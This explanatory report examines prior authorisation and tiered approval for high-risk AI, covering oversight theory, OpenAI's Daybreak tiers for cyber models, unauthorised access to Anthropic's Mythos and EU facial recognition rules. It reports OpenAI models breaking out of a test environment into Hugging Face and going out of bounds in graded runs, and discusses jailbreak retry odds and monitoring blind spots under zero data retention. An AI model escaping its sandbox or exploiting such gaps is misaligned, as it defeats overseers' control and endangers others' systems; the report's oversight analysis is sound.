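# Prior authorisation and tiered approval for high-risk AI capabilities, and whether they constrain use

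## How an approval scheme works and when it can limit use

Prior authorisation is a rule that a capability may not be used for a given purpose until a named person or body has approved that use. Judges approve wiretaps under such rules, insurers approve costly treatments and commanders approve air strikes. AI developers and governments have extended the practice to AI systems that can find flaws in software, identify a face in a crowd or run commands on a computer unattended. Most schemes sort uses into tiers, each with its own level of approval, and more dangerous uses need approval at a higher level. Supporters expect a scheme to stop improper uses and let proper ones through. Testing this means finding out whether people used the capability differently because somebody had to approve it first. The evidence comes partly from AI systems and partly from older schemes, such as search warrants,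 whose approvals researchers and auditors have counted.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a police force runs an AI system that estimates where a person has been from phone and camera records. The force has trained forty officers on the system and given them standing approval, which is approval of a user or organisation that covers many later uses. These officers may trace a lost phone whenever its owner consents. They need approval from a superintendent who has no part in the investigation to trace a named person without consent, and from a judge to trace everybody who was near a certain place. An escalation trigger is a fact about a use that moves it to a higher tier. The triggers in this scheme are the lack of consent and the number of people traced; other schemes use the target or the expected harm.

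A detective wants to know where a man suspected of four warehouse burglaries spent the past two weeks. The man has not consented, so she needs per-use approval (also called case-by-case approval), which covers one specified use. Her form gives the suspect's name, the offence, the dates and what she has already tried. The superintendent is the approver, the person or body whose consent the rule requires. He must apply a set standard, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a serious offence and no less intrusive way to get the evidence. He asks why she needs fourteen days when the burglaries took place on four nights, and approves only those four. His approval expires after 72 hours.

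If the man had been holding a hostage, the detective could have used the emergency exception, which lets officers start first and seek approval afterwards. This force would give her 24 hours to file the request, and if the superintendent refused it, she would have to delete what she had found. Without the deletion rule, an officer who called an ordinary case an emergency could keep the result even if the superintendent refused.

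The system records the request, the decision and the use in a log as each happens. Three months later an outside inspector carries out an audit, which is a later check of logged uses against the rules by someone other than the user and the approver. The inspector compares the detective's searches with the one the superintendent approved and finds a second search, covering a fifth night, that the detective ran a day after the approval expired. The software had checked that an approval existed but not its dates. As a penalty, the force suspends the detective's access for a month.

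### Standing approval, logs and audits

To give the forty officers standing approval, someone examined their training and purpose once, and nobody reviews their individual searches. Under per-use approval, a person must approve each search, which takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has terms for the same choice. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Review from over the loop can handle large volumes but catches harm to an individual late, so the book favours layering the arrangements according to the stakes, as tiered approval does.

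A standing approval can also become outdated. *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach's commentary on corporate governance, describes systems that keep their approval and their place on the risk register while their practical role changes. This can happen when a supplier updates the system, or when staff begin to rank documents with a tool that the firm had approved for summarising them. If an update let the invented police system predict where a person will be tomorrow, the forty officers' approval would still be formally valid, though nobody had considered that use. An expiry date requires a review at fixed intervals, and Erpenbach would also treat material updates and new integrations as events that may reopen the approval. The commentary discusses types of case but gives no counts, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

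Approval, logging and audit can each exist without the others, though people often speak of them as one safeguard. A superintendent can consent by telephone and leave no record. A system can log every search even if nobody has the power to stop one, and a log can go unread for years. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates first-degree overseers, who can affect the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards, for example by checking system logs. Approvers belong to the first group and auditors to the second. Auditors depend on what the log contains, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that later review needs a record of actions as well as predictions. The inspector would have little to check if the police system's log held only location estimates, without what officers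 searched for and did next.

A log kept at the approval step also misses bypasses, which are uses of the capability that never pass through that step. A bypass can be deliberate. For example, the detective might borrow a login from a neighbouring force that doesn't require approval. It can also result from how the system is built. An engineer, meaning no harm, might build a dashboard that reruns yesterday's searches every night.

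### When a signature is a check

A scheme can have everything described so far on paper while the superintendent signs every request he receives. Sign-off is substantive when the approver examines the request and has the information, time and power to refuse it. It is nominal when the approver consents without an examination that could have led to refusal. The superintendent's sign-off was substantive when he had the dates and reasons in front of him, took ten minutes and cut the request down. If he had two hundred forms to sign in an hour, he would have eighteen seconds for each, and his sign-off would become nominal even though the form and signature were the same.

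Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for nominal human involvement, where a person merely rubber-stamps an otherwise automated process. His examples include European border guards, who by one estimate have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and drivers of partly self-driving cars, who need around 10 seconds for basic control and 30 to 40 for adequate control. He lists seven things to look at: time, qualification, liability, support, whether the person must adapt to the system, access to information, and authority to change the decision. On liability, Wagner thinks that the more blame the human bears if things go wrong, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to take it.

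Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An overseer must have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and does not count as power. The condition on intentions goes beyond the test above, since an approver who could refuse may not want to. A superintendent whose own promotion depends on the burglary clear-up rate has a reason to approve, as does one who must write a report after each refusal but not after each consent. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to justify an override can keep people from overriding when they should. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) points to a related effect on overseers. Participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt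 less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one.

The approval rate, the share of requests that the approver grants, is the easiest number to obtain, but it is not enough to determine which kind of sign-off took place. The standard example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, an American court that hears government requests for surveillance in secret, normally with no opposing party. Between 1979 and 2012 agencies filed 33,900 requests and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Critics took this as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replies that agencies choose what to file. An application takes staff time and puts the agency's reputation at risk, a denied one gains it nothing, and lawyers who have filed thousands know what the judges accept.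 A staff attorney also passes the duty judge's preliminary view to the government, which can then add information before it submits a final application, or decide not to submit one. Over three months of 2013 the presiding judge reported that the court had prompted substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

Clarke finds that other judges who hear only one side have an equally lopsided record, approving 99.93% of 50,419 wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012. This supports the prediction but doesn't prove the explanation, because those judges might also approve requests without real scrutiny, an objection Clarke accepts as credible. Changes to requests are also hard to count. An article on the legal site Lawfare reports that of 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2%. The presiding judge's figure also included changes to information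 the government supplied, which probably explains much of the gap. In March 2026, according to the trade news service MLex (2026), a former chief judge again said that the judges frequently make agencies modify their requests, though a judge of the court is hardly a neutral source.

By contrast, Wagner argues that a person who almost always agrees with the machine very likely has too little agency. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Clarke writes about lawyers who drop weak requests before filing, while Wagner writes about people who confirm whatever a system shows them. A refusal rate near zero is much more worrying when nobody has removed the weak cases beforehand. Better evidence would be how many drafts applicants changed or withdrew, how long approvers spent on each, and what happened when an auditor submitted a deliberately defective request.

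### Three ways to reduce improper use

An approver can prevent an improper use by refusing the request. People may also decide not to try because they expect a refusal, find the form too much trouble, or fear what an auditor will find later. Finally, an audit can find an improper use after the fact and lead to a suspension, deleted results or a corrected rule. These measures cannot undo the use but may prevent another.

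Without logs or audits, an approval scheme can still limit use through refusal. A conscientious superintendent with real authority will stop bad searches even if nobody records his decisions, though no outsider could confirm that he does. Deterrence still works in part. The detective will not bother to file a request she expects him to refuse, which is enough for Clarke's argument, but she has no reason to fear discovery if she finds a way to bypass him. Later detection requires all three of a log, somebody who reads it, and a penalty, so without logs or audits it depends on a chance complaint or a leak.

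Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to measure, because it consists of requests that nobody made. A form tedious enough to discourage improper searches will also discourage some proper ones, and a fall in requests does not show which kind declined.

### Why a clean log can hide more misuse

Auditors usually report a compliance rate, which is the share of reviewed uses that they find to follow the rules. This rate can mislead because it gives no information about uses that nobody reviewed.

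Suppose officers want to make 1,000 searches in a year, 950 of them proper and 50 improper. The approver grants every proper request and refuses 80% of the improper ones. If all the requests reach the approver, 40 improper searches are refused and 10 go ahead. The log then holds 960 searches, 950 of them proper, so the compliance rate is 98.96%.

Suppose instead that half of the improper searches bypass approval and leave no entry in the log. The approver sees the other 25, refuses 20 and lets 5 through. Together with the 25 that bypassed approval, that makes 30 improper searches, three times as many as before. The log contains 955 searches, 950 of them proper, so the compliance rate rises to 99.48%. The true rate, over all 980 searches that took place, is 96.94%. The table adds three variants, assuming that the auditor recognises every improper search in the log.

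| Invented arrangement | Improper searches that occur | Approval rate | Compliance rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver signs everything, nobody bypasses | 50 | 100% | 95.00% |
| Approver refuses 80% of improper requests, nobody bypasses | 10 | 96.00% | 98.96% |
| Same approver, half of the improper searches bypass | 30 | 97.95% | 99.48% |
| Same approver, all improper searches bypass | 50 | 100% | 100% |
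| Same approver, fear of refusal or penalty prevents 40 improper attempts, nobody bypasses | 2 | 99.17% | 99.79% |

Approval rates don't separate good arrangements from bad ones, since the best arrangement in the table and the two worst all have rates above 99%. Compliance doesn't either, because the scheme with the perfect score stops nothing. Sampling adds to the problem, because an auditor who drew 100 of the 955 logged searches at random in the half-bypass case would find no improper search about 57% of the time. Telling the arrangements apart requires a count of uses from a source other than the approval log, such as the server's own record of every search it ran.

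### Automation bias and Green's objection

The calculation assumed the 80%. In many AI schemes the approver judges machine output, such as a suspected match or a proposed command, and people do this with uneven accuracy. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which people overlook problems the system failed to flag or act on its wrong advice. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. The effect of effort matters for approval schemes because refusing a request usually takes more effort than approving it.

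The tendency to over-rely on a system varies with the person and the job. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine had used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of professionals doing something close to their own work found much weaker evidence or none. That is encouraging for schemes with expert approvers. It is less encouraging where an approver has a long queue and nothing to lose by consenting, because that position is closer to the online workers'. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system nearly always gets things right, and that a quiet period can make them careless. Having people reach their own view before they see the system's seems to reduce over-reliance, though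 users like such systems less. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely, but awareness does not give an approver more time or information.

Ben Green (2021) used findings like these to make a broader objection. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt without fixing the flaws, and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who signed. Some research is consistent with his claim that oversight makes systems look safer. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more after hearing that a human was in the loop, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*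 (2025) cites work suggesting that such arrangements increase uptake of AI while potentially lowering accuracy. This changes the baseline for judging an approval scheme. Ten improper searches is a good result if there would otherwise have been fifty, but if a police force bought the system only because a superintendent would sign for each search, then without the scheme the system would not have been used for any.

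Green's evidence is about people who check a machine's output. It applies less strongly to an approver who, like the superintendent, judges a colleague's written request before any machine has run. The criticism that human checks give false reassurance applies in both cases.

The main reply is that whether oversight works depends on conditions designers can change. Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed. They cite operators who caught automated systems' errors, training that shows people wrong outputs so they learn to spot them, and a design that made decisions more accurate on certain tasks by limiting the human to a set of answers proposed by the machine. Laux accepts most of Green's diagnosis and proposes designing oversight for fallible overseers, with written justifications, mandates that expire, collective decisions, limits on what any one institution may decide, accountability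 before courts, and transparency. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

Green's alternative is also a form of prior authorisation. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, give empirical support for any human oversight it proposes, and win approval in a democratic public review. The disagreement is therefore over what people should approve and who carries the burden of proof. Green has the better case on the burden of proof, because showing that oversight can work under good conditions does not show that a particular scheme meets those conditions. Laboratory studies alone will not show that either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on the subject either tests people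 on artificial verification tasks or stays conceptual. Records from working schemes, such as those for releasing restricted cyber models or approving military strikes, come from approvers who had real queues and real reasons to say yes.

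## Restricted cyber models at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both make AI models that can find security flaws in software, and both reserve the strongest versions for customers they have approved. They do this because attackers and defenders need the same skill. A bank that wants to repair its payment system must first find the flaw, and its engineers may write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to prove that the flaw matters. A thief needs the same flaw and exploit, and may type the same request into the model. A filter that checks only the request must therefore block both or allow both, whereas an approval scheme also takes into account who is asking.

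AI models have quickly become better at hacking. One common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra, now sold as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity.

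The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model needs extra protection. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer as soon as the computer's browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

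OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model rated Critical. It decides who may use the model with fewer safeguards through a separate programme called Daybreak. The Next Web drew this distinction between safeguards and access when OpenAI released an earlier cyber model.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which users proved their identity through an automated check. By mid-April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with further tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive with security work. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026)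 named the first organisations to sign up, including Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare.

In June OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive testing with the system owner's permission. In August it replaced the two levels that required approval with tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added another specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, followed on 5 November.

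In June OpenAI wanted customers to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work, separate from anything that served their own clients. OpenAI's later rules, in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, let an administrator switch Daybreak on for one internal project within a larger account. Customers no longer need a second account, but the separation now depends on a setting that their own administrator controls.

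### What each tier allows

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak help page described three access tiers, called standard, Blue and Red. Under standard access, anyone can use the general models for code review, patching and threat modelling. Blue is for defensive work that looks more like an attack, such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch fixes a vulnerability. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Approval for Blue or Red reduces refusals, but some safeguards remain at every tier. The table shows how the tiers apply to each group of models.

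| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
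| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

The level of approval required depends on both the kind of work and the strength of the model, but not on the target, so a test of a small charity's website and a test of a power company's control system can fall in the same tier. OpenAI uses safeguards on the model, rather than a higher level of approval, to limit requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

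OpenAI's access tiers can shift after an announcement, as they did with Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced security work and then widen access through Blue. At the end of November, Blue alone still left Astra's standard safeguards in place, and a user with Blue could get reduced refusals only if their employer's workspace had approval for Red.

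The best available measure of what each tier relaxes is an internal test that OpenAI published in August. It used requests for advanced work, such as linking exploits together, bypassing a login or raising an ordinary user's privileges. According to Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2% through Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% through Red, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

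For advanced work, only the approval for Red mattered, because Blue made almost no difference. The test provides little evidence about everyday defensive work, which is what Blue is for. Part of the jump also comes from training, because the cyber models are separate models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, the filters around the model. OpenAI also trains refusals into the model itself, which probably explains why removing the filters changed so little.

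Some of the programme's intended users think Blue is too strict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which security researchers complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run, and remove its guardrails without approval. The argument is strong where open models can do the same work, because a refusal then hinders defenders more than attackers. It is weaker for the capabilities that earned Astra its Critical rating, if open models don't yet have them.

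### Getting approval and switching it on

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Governments apply through a separate form. Any employee of a company can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use, and may ask for evidence of its identity. Persona, an identity-checking service, verifies the business's identity, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. Buying a product or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

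OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion concerns potential benefit rather than harm, so it could favour a large security firm over an equally trustworthy but unknown researcher.

The reviewers can refuse, and the questions give them relevant information. Whether their sign-off is substantive also depends on how long they spend on the review and whether they are willing to refuse. OpenAI has a financial reason to approve customers because it earns money from them, but an attack by an approved customer would damage the company.

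Approval takes effect only after the customer turns on access. A workspace owner chooses which users and groups can use Daybreak, and the owner of an API account, which lets the customer's software send requests to the model, chooses which projects can use it. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must then turn on a switch, which is off by default, before they make a request. API requests include a setting that specifies the tier. There are exceptions, because some earlier models keep their previous behaviour in products that lack the switch.

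Red adds technical conditions. Organisations must enforce single sign-on, so that staff use one company login that the employer can cancel. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified, and by default it accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. The Next Web reported that OpenAI has also required a hardware security key for every individual Daybreak account since 1 September. These measures make a stolen or borrowed password less useful, but they don't limit what authorised users ask the model to do.

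### Nobody outside approves the task

Under Daybreak, OpenAI grants standing approval to an organisation or, for Blue, to an individual. An organisation's administrators choose which people and projects the approval covers. The switch in Codex is not per-use approval, because the person who wants to make the request sets it themselves.

Suppose a retailer obtains Red in October to test its own website. In December, an engineer there wants to test a supplier's login page, which OpenAI's rules allow only if the supplier has explicitly agreed. The engineer turns on the switch and starts, and nobody at OpenAI asks for proof of that agreement first. If the supplier hasn't agreed, the retailer has broken the rules, but nobody had a chance to notice at the approval step. In the invented police scheme, the superintendent would have asked about the particular search.

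OpenAI advises customers to name one person to run the first project and another to review it, and to keep people involved in decisions about serious findings. This may catch mistakes, but both people work for the customer and may share its interest in getting the test done.

Standing approval has practical advantages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Having a person approve each step would have held up that work, and the approver might soon have started signing without reading. OpenAI could instead approve each engagement once, before work begins, after the customer names the target and submits the owner's permission. The decision would then take the target into account without requiring a person to review every command. However, this would delay urgent repairs, and OpenAI would need to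 check that the permissions were genuine.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI relies on automatic checks instead. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, these include cyber-specific monitoring and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. The Vanguard USA adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Software can examine every request, which a human approver could not. But it cannot phone the supplier to confirm that the user has permission, so it probably has to rely on the user's word.

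Approving users also doesn't address harm that a model does on its own. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the test, with reduced cyber refusals, so checking the user's identity would not have helped. International Business Times reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Even at the lower rate, 10,000 runs would include about 7 violations, which might matter a great deal if one of them reached a hospital's network.

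### What monitoring loses under zero data retention

Nobody outside the customer examines each task beforehand, so OpenAI has to find misuse while it happens or afterwards. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. If a company reports a break-in, an investigator can check the retained logs to see whether an approved user asked for help with it.

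Zero data retention removes most of that record. OpenAI offers it to API customers it approves, and keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. A hospital may reasonably want to keep patient records off a supplier's servers, and a bank may reasonably worry about a supplier storing a list of its unrepaired flaws. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, but a customer can request it separately. A customer may therefore hold both standing approvals, in which case the model refuses fewer of its requests and OpenAI has less to check later.

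Filters can still examine each request as it passes through. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that these systems look at each interaction by itself, while some serious risks appear only across several. For example, a user might ask on Monday how a certain remote-login product handles passwords, on Wednesday why a malformed message makes it crash, and on Friday how to move a large folder off a server without slowing the network. A defender might ask any of these questions, but together they look more like preparation for a theft. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot connect them.

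Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has filters beyond the model's own refusals, so the ten-attempt figure is only an illustration. It does show why a provider would want to detect repeated failed attempts before one succeeds.

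### How Private Safety Processing is meant to work

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Records of a customer's interactions stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers in encrypted form, with the customer holding the keys. OpenAI's automated systems check these records for patterns across related interactions. When they detect a risk, they send the company a signal that identifies the type of activity without showing the underlying text. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the customer (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*). The customer can investigate with its own records but must share relevant information with OpenAI to appeal.

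By November, OpenAI generally also required Private Safety Processing for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest model, with zero data retention. If it works as OpenAI describes, it would restore the ability to connect requests that a user makes on different days. But its signals would be harder to interpret for customers whose permitted work resembles an attack. A signal that a user is developing exploits would be suspicious at most businesses, but a Red customer has approval to develop them. Whether that customer's use is proper depends on whether the target's owner agreed, and a signal that gives only the type of activity would not show this. OpenAI would have to ask the customer, who might be the one breaking the rules.

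The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how the system would handle false alarms. The protection also depends on complete stored records. If a customer could delete or alter them before the software examined them, the pattern would disappear, so OpenAI's technical requirements for storage matter a great deal.

As a fallback, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and store that customer's content in encrypted logs, which OpenAI staff may not read unless the law requires it. It can also let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. In both cases it must notify the customer in writing beforehand. This notice is fair to an honest company with one dishonest employee and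 may help it find that person, but it would also warn a company whose managers were planning an attack.

In each of these arrangements, the checker is either OpenAI, which gave the approval, or the customer, who used the model, so none of them amounts to an audit. Under zero data retention, an outside inspector could review a customer's use only if the customer handed over the records.

### Company figures and outside tests

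Outsiders have confirmed part of what OpenAI says about its models' skill. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the V8 engine of Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed one of them. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, classified as high severity. The benchmark scores call for more caution because OpenAI produced them itself, and International Business Times describes independent verification as limited. The same applies to the 95% completion rate, the 91.5% refusal rate and the 0.07% of runs that went out of bounds.

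Outsiders can confirm a model's skill more easily than they can confirm that the restrictions on it work. Firefox's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real. Checking whether Daybreak keeps out the wrong people would require someone to apply under a false identity, or to get approval and then attempt something forbidden under controlled conditions. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, were starting independent evaluations of the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors could test the automatic checks that the standing approvals depend on.

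Few figures on the approvals are available. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but neither its help page nor its onboarding guide gives the number of applications, refusals or revocations. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports the company's statement that attempts to misuse AI have increased, but gives no number. As with the American surveillance court, a refusal rate alone would not show whether the initial review worked. The number of approved customers whom OpenAI later suspended, and the reasons, would be better evidence.

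### Anthropic's release of Mythos and the contractor route

Anthropic began with a narrower release, Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, which gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The partners included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), and the public had no access. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber in much the same way, but it lets ordinary customers use the underlying model, Astra, with standard safeguards. A company that withholds a model from the public doesn't need to tell good public requests from bad ones, but it does need to keep unauthorised users out.

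Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model without authorisation on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and someone employed at a contractor working with Anthropic appeared to be involved. Fortune (2026) also describes one member of the group as a contractor.

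Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group first gained access on 7 April, before CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency. eWeek places the access a few days after the release, but Bloomberg is the better source for the date because it did the original reporting. The other articles largely repeat Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little evidence.

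Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments. It said it had no evidence that the reported access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Anthropic did not confirm the access, but the live demonstration makes it likely that it was real. The demonstration doesn't show how much the group did with the model.

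If the reports are right, this access bypassed the approval process, and an auditor who compared Glasswing's partners with Anthropic's approvals might have found nothing wrong. The contractor's environment provided a second route to access. Standing approvals are vulnerable to this kind of failure because approving one organisation can give access to many people whom the approver never considered.

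OpenAI's later conditions for Red would have made such a bypass harder. A list of approved network addresses would stop a contractor's friends from connecting from home, unless they could route their traffic through the contractor's systems. A hardware key is harder to share than a password. Neither measure would stop a contractor with valid access from entering requests for a friend, and only monitoring the requests could help with that.

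Anthropic's wording suggests, without proving it, that the company learned of the access from journalists rather than from its own monitoring. If so, records of use would be important for finding out what the group had asked for. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic later adopted a 30-day retention policy for business customers who want to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model. If such a policy had covered the contractor's environment in April, investigators would still have had records of the full two weeks of use on the day Bloomberg published, whereas under zero data retention the prompts and answers would already have been gone.

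Some customers objected to handing over sensitive data, and Anthropic has since announced a less strict arrangement, under which companies with zero-retention policies will keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. This protects their secrets from Anthropic, but in a case like April's, the only record might then be held by the company through which the outsiders got in.

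## Live facial recognition in the European Union and Britain

OpenAI decides which customers may use its strongest cyber models but doesn't approve each task. The European Union's AI Act is stricter about police scanning faces in public, requiring a court or an independent authority to approve each use before it begins. In England and Wales, a senior officer in the same police force gives the approval.

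### Live and after-the-event matching

Live facial recognition software finds the face of each person who walks past a camera, turns its measurements into a string of numbers called a template, and compares this with the templates of wanted people in a reference database, which British police call a watchlist. If two templates are similar enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. The software has to make a template for everybody who passes, because it can only identify people on the watchlist by comparing templates.

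After-the-event matching uses stored images. A detective might compare a still of a robber from a shop's recording with custody photographs, or search a month of station footage for a known suspect. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that police can't avoid the rules on live matching by adding a minor delay. It also distinguishes identification from verification, such as unlocking a phone with your face, which the ban on live use doesn't cover.

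Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when few wanted people pass the camera. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day, five of them are on the police watchlist, and the software wrongly matches one passer-by in 10,000. It would flag about ten innocent people, so even if it found all five wanted people, two thirds of its alerts would be wrong. Approval before the scan doesn't prevent these errors, which is why the AI Act also has rules about what police may do after an alert.

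### What Article 5 bans and permits

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using live facial recognition in places open to the public, including privately owned ones such as shopping centres. The ban does not cover businesses that scan faces for their own protection, though other laws may stop them. When a Czech football club planned a facial recognition system, lawyers argued that it would be illegal and fans of several clubs unfurled banners against it, according to *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups.

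Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* lists the ban's three exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Finally, they may use it to find a suspect in a crime on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. In each case the use must be strictly necessary, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person.

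Police can lawfully use live matching under one of these three exceptions only if their member state has passed a law adopting it. A member state may adopt all, some or none of the exceptions, and its law must specify which crimes count and how police request approval.

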